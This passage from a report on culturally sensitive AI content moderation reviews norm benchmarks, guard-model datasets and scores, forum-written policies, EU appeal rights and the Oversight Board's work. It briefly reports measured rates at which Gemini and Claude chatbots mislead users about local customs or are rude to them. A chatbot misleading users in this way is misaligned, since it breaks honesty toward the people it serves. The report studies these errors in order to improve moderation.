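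Given the exact rule, the best model was right less than 82% of the time, while two graduate students scored 95.6% on a sample of the stories. Given only the country and a value, models scored below 60%, while people still scored above 90% in a small test. Stating the rule therefore helped the models a great deal, but they still sometimes misapplied it. The models were from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

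A bare rule also doesn't specify when it applies. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposed recording each norm with its culture and situation, whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language, and whether law or custom enforces it. The record also includes whether the norm applies between people or between a person and an AI. For example, "Relatives bear bad news on a patient's behalf" is a norm between people, so it wouldn't justify a chatbot in misleading Grandma if she asked about her own test results.

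Cheng and colleagues also record whether a norm is worded as a command or as a description of what people do. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, they class as descriptive a norm that people in Singapore "must always" address the eldest in the household politely, although "must always" sounds like a command.

They then checked how often chatbots' answers broke norms from NormAd, either by misleading the user about customs between people or by being rude to the user. When the user's question named the country, Gemini 2 Flash misled users less often (16% of the time, down from 22%), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more often (7%, up from 4%). Another language model detected the violations and no experts checked its results, so the exact figures are provisional.

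In *NormCraft* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model write scenarios based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. In each scenario, somebody was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it. The researchers then trained a second model to infer the norm from the scenario. In use, this second model writes out the norms that seem relevant, and an unmodified chatbot receives them before it answers.

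When a specially trained generator wrote out the norms, the chatbot's answers to culturally sensitive questions reflected at least one of the expected norms 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without this help. Looking up norms in the training material by similarity didn't help (49% to 51%), so having the right norm somewhere in a database isn't enough. But when two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, a generator that had only seen three examples did about as well as the trained one (75% and 73%). The special training may therefore matter less than writing out the norms.

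NormCraft improves advice, but nobody has shown that it improves harm labels. Its help can also easily turn into stereotyping. In the researchers' main illustration, someone asks about sunscreen and the chatbot adds recommendations about culturally appropriate clothing. Some travellers would welcome this, but a woman who grew up in the country and dresses as she likes might not. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system can present a country as uniform and treat a common practice as an obligation. They recommend letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

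All these methods depend on identifying which culture's norms to apply. A system that guesses from a name, language or location can apply the wrong norms even when it gets the person's background right. For example, applying "the Korean norm" against telling patients their diagnosis would have been wrong for nearly half of the Korean Americans in the 1995 Los Angeles survey. Asking the user is slower, but it also avoids storing guesses about people's ethnicity.

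### Local data and translated data

Operators can also train a classifier on examples from the places where people will use it. The cheapest way is to adapt and translate English examples by machine. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA did this without human input. One language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for a different culture. For India, a request for a joke about Jews became one about "Sardars", a term for Sikh men. The researchers then translated the results by machine. The final dataset has about 387,000 examples in nine languages.

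A guard model trained on plain translations reached an average F1 score of 81.69 across eight tests. With the cultural rewriting, it reached 82.78, a small gain. On three of the tests, the rewriting made no difference or slightly lowered the score.

One reason may be that the method removes the most useful examples. After the rewriting, four language models voted on whether each example was harmful, and the researchers kept it only if the vote matched the original English label. A joke about the king is harmless in Britain, but if the models judged the Thai version harmful, the pipeline would discard it. The classifier can learn new names and festivals from the remaining examples, but it has little chance to learn that the same act is acceptable in one country and offensive in another.

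The scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. At least two of the eight tests, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, are collections of harmful prompts, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

Tasawong and colleagues tested guard models on translated and locally written material. For the translated material, people corrected machine translations of ordinary English safety tests. For the local material, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe requests about them. To create the requests about taboos, the researchers took a list of 120 things not to do in each country and put them into templates, such as a request for content that encourages people to do them. The table gives the models' scores in the local languages, out of 100.

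| Model | Translated general requests | Locally written requests | Requests about taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 98.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION (27B) | 88.5 | 97.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 90.4 | 95.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90.6 | 95.3 | 45.9 |

The models did better on the locally written requests than on the translated ones. Mentioning a Burmese festival doesn't cause errors if the request is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous. Classifiers do worse when the correct label depends on knowing that something is taboo. Language explains little of this, because scores on the taboo requests were only about five points higher in English.

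However, the drop of roughly 36 points from general to taboo requests overstates the problem. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of harmful items. That share was about half in the first two columns but probably lower for the taboo requests, because many of them were "sensitive" and counted as safe. The drop was only 21 points on the taboo *answers*, where "sensitive" counted as harmful.

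An instruction to consider a country's norms is of little use to a model that doesn't know them. Adding one raised the score on taboo requests by 7.3 points for SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 points for Llama 3.3.

Llama Guard 3, one of the strongest models in the study, made both kinds of error. It wrongly flagged the request, the answer or both in 13% of the wholly safe exchanges, and it passed a quarter of the wholly harmful ones as safe. Gemma 3, by contrast, flagged too much.

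*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a similar resource for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. A language model wrote local scenarios in English, with two safe and two unsafe requests for each. Three native speakers labelled every request, and others corrected the machine translations. This design is good for finding false alarms because safe and unsafe requests share a setting. For example, a classifier that reacts to any mention of ethnic tension will wrongly flag the safe requests in a scenario about it.

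Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less, when tossing a coin would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models mostly flagged too much. Leading commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. So a company that uses a specialised guard model in Hausa because it is cheap may get many more mistakes than with a general model.

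Azime and colleagues also trained a guard model with only 270 million parameters, which was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. A small organisation could afford to run it. But they trained and tested it on text produced by the same process, so it may do worse on real messages from people in Lagos or Addis Ababa.

They also found that some chatbots write African languages so badly that their answers to dangerous requests are useless. Anyone who simply counts refusals will record these answers as safe behaviour, even though the chatbot would have been just as useless to someone with a harmless question.

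None of these three projects cleanly compares classifiers trained on locally written examples with classifiers trained on translations. CultureGuard compares two machine-made datasets, SEA-SafeguardBench is only a test set, and AfriGuard's text started out in English. Locally written examples would probably help most with taboos, but this is an inference.

Local data can also reflect local censorship. Tasawong and colleagues told their labellers that a text should be appropriate for the country "in terms of tradition and regulation". That works for rules about temples, but if a government outlaws criticism of its leader, a leaflet against him breaks a regulation and a classifier may learn to label it harmful. Even without such training, widely used models are less likely to criticise regimes that restrict speech, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).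 A company that adapts its rules to a country therefore has to decide whether to follow the views of the people there or those of their government.

### Policies that communities write

If each forum on a site writes its own rules, nobody has to guess members' culture from their names, because members chose which forum to join. A guard model that takes a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can apply each forum's rules. A forum for families of hospice patients might write, "Relatives may discuss withholding a prognosis from a patient who asked not to know. Flag plans to hide letters for financial gain." A forum about elder abuse might flag any plan to hide an old person's mail. The same two messages about Grandma would then be classified as safe in the first forum and get a warning in the second.

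This deals with rules that cover too much, and a forum can fix a bad rule the same afternoon. It only works if the guard model follows the text. Evidence for that is mixed:

- OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. It managed this less than half the time. The standard is strict, since a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.
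- In NormAd, models misapplied a one-sentence rule in nearly a fifth of the stories or more.
- Adding definitions of reclaimed slurs or of hate speech to the prompt didn't reliably help.
- *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test built around policies for African settings, found that guard models designed to read a policy made better use of it than fixed ones, but still struggled in African languages.

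A forum's moderators can check whether a guard model follows a written policy by collecting 200 messages that should pass under one policy and fail under another, then running the model on them with each policy. If it flags 80% of the messages under the strict policy and 70% under the lenient one, the wording of the policy has little effect on its decisions.

Computing cost is another limit. If a policy is 400 to 600 tokens long, as OpenAI recommends, checking a million messages requires the model to process 400 to 600 million tokens of policy text, unless the software can reuse earlier work. Operators may therefore use a small classifier to select which messages the guard model checks, as OpenAI does. The guard model can then clear harmless messages that the classifier flagged, but it never sees the messages that the classifier passed. If a forum adds an unusual rule, such as a ban on gossip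 about a local feud, the classifier may not flag messages that break it, and the rule may go unenforced.

Different rules for different forums also make moderation less consistent, since a user could lose a post in one forum and keep the same post in another. This seems acceptable if each forum publishes its policy, because people already expect a church group and a comedy club to have different standards. It is much less acceptable for threats. The message from the father who wrote that his daughter would never leave the house again shouldn't be labeled differently because his town's forum voted for that. To prevent this, a platform can set some rules that no forum may weaken.

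Platform-wide rules against threats leave open who writes a forum's other rules. In most forums, a few moderators write them, and they may belong to the same family, class or generation. If the members vote instead, group B can lose again. A forum could require approval from the people a rule particularly affects, such as elderly members when the rule is about what relatives may hide from them. That takes time, and volunteers may not do it.

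### Explanations and complaints

Any set of rules will lead to some wrong decisions, so people need a way to challenge them. York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability has to keep pace with automation.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a company that removes a post or restricts an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the rule that the user broke, the facts behind the decision and whether the company used automated means. On all but small platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise the company's answer, which can't come from automated systems alone. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the company.

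These rights matter because Meta's users have reported that they could often appeal only to another AI system. The rights also cover missed harms, so someone who reports a threatening post can complain if the platform leaves it up.

The law also requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these down by official EU language. This is close to what outsiders would need to check Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes. But Arabic, Turkish and Hindi aren't official EU languages, and neither are dialects, so a platform could comply without revealing how it treats Arabic speakers in Marseille.

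A company that measures its errors by counting successful complaints can greatly underestimate them. Suppose it removes 100,000 posts automatically and 10,000 of the removals are mistakes. If 3% of the wrongly treated users complain and reviewers restore 80% of their posts, the company reverses 240 decisions. Its measured error rate would be 0.24%, when the true rate is 10%. If speakers of one language complain five times as often as speakers of another, the system will also appear five times as inaccurate for them, even if the true rates are equal.

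A random sample avoids this because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If people who know the language check 1,000 randomly chosen removals, their estimate of the share that were mistaken will usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure. To estimate missed harms, the company would need a separate sample of posts it left up.

Few people appeal, so appeals shouldn't be relied on for statistics, but low use doesn't justify abolishing them. Many people don't complain because they don't know how. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that before the Board existed, Facebook users often didn't know how to appeal or which rule they had supposedly broken. Others may give up because they expect the same answer again. A clear statement of reasons helps with the first problem, and a reviewer who understands the post helps with the second.

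*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report by the civil-society organisation ECNL, calls human moderators vital for understanding context but notes that review is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. Reviewing only complaints is still much cheaper than reviewing every flag. If 3% of the users behind the 58,500 flags in the earlier example complained, reviewing each complaint for five minutes would take about 146 hours, compared with 975 hours for reviewing every flag.

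A complaint form can also collect context the classifier lacked. It could let people choose the reviewer's language or dialect and add a sentence of explanation, such as "We've been rude to each other like this for years." The platform would then learn about a relationship only when the user chose to mention it, instead of storing years of family messages. People can lie on the form, so a claim of friendship should count for less if the other person reported the message.

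### The Oversight Board's work on language models

The Oversight Board is the best-known external body that reviews moderation decisions. Its 20 experts make binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms and issue recommendations that Meta has to answer. They can hear only a tiny share of disputes, so they have most of their effect by changing the rules.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the four co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to Meta's March 2026 announcement of its move to AI moderation. They wrote that the plan could bring significant benefits if it met its goals, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. In June, MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board saw "serious questions" of due process in how Meta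 deactivates accounts.

On 1 October, the Oversight Board began a larger project to advise all technology companies on using language models for moderation, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board hopes that such models will improve moderation in languages with little training data, but notes that they have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has called for independent oversight during the change to language models and for data that would let outsiders judge performance. It has not yet published its guidance, but has asked the public how to test and audit these systems, when to pass a case to a person, and how appeals should work.

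The access is useful because few outsiders can examine a working system. But it is confidential, so the public will have to trust the Board's account unless Meta releases error rates by language.

Some of the replies are about missed harm rather than over-caution. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Board that hateful posts can look harmless without context. One Instagram video celebrated the Holocaust with the caption "6 million" and a picture of a juice box, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who knows the code will remove the video, but a classifier that goes by words will probably miss it. An operator who brings in reviewers with local knowledge to reduce false alarms should therefore expect correct removals to rise too, because those reviewers will also find harm that nobody else noticed.

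Even with better reviewers, appeals come after the decision. If a support forum blocks a relative's question about what to tell Grandma, she may already have died by the time a reviewer restores it ten days later.
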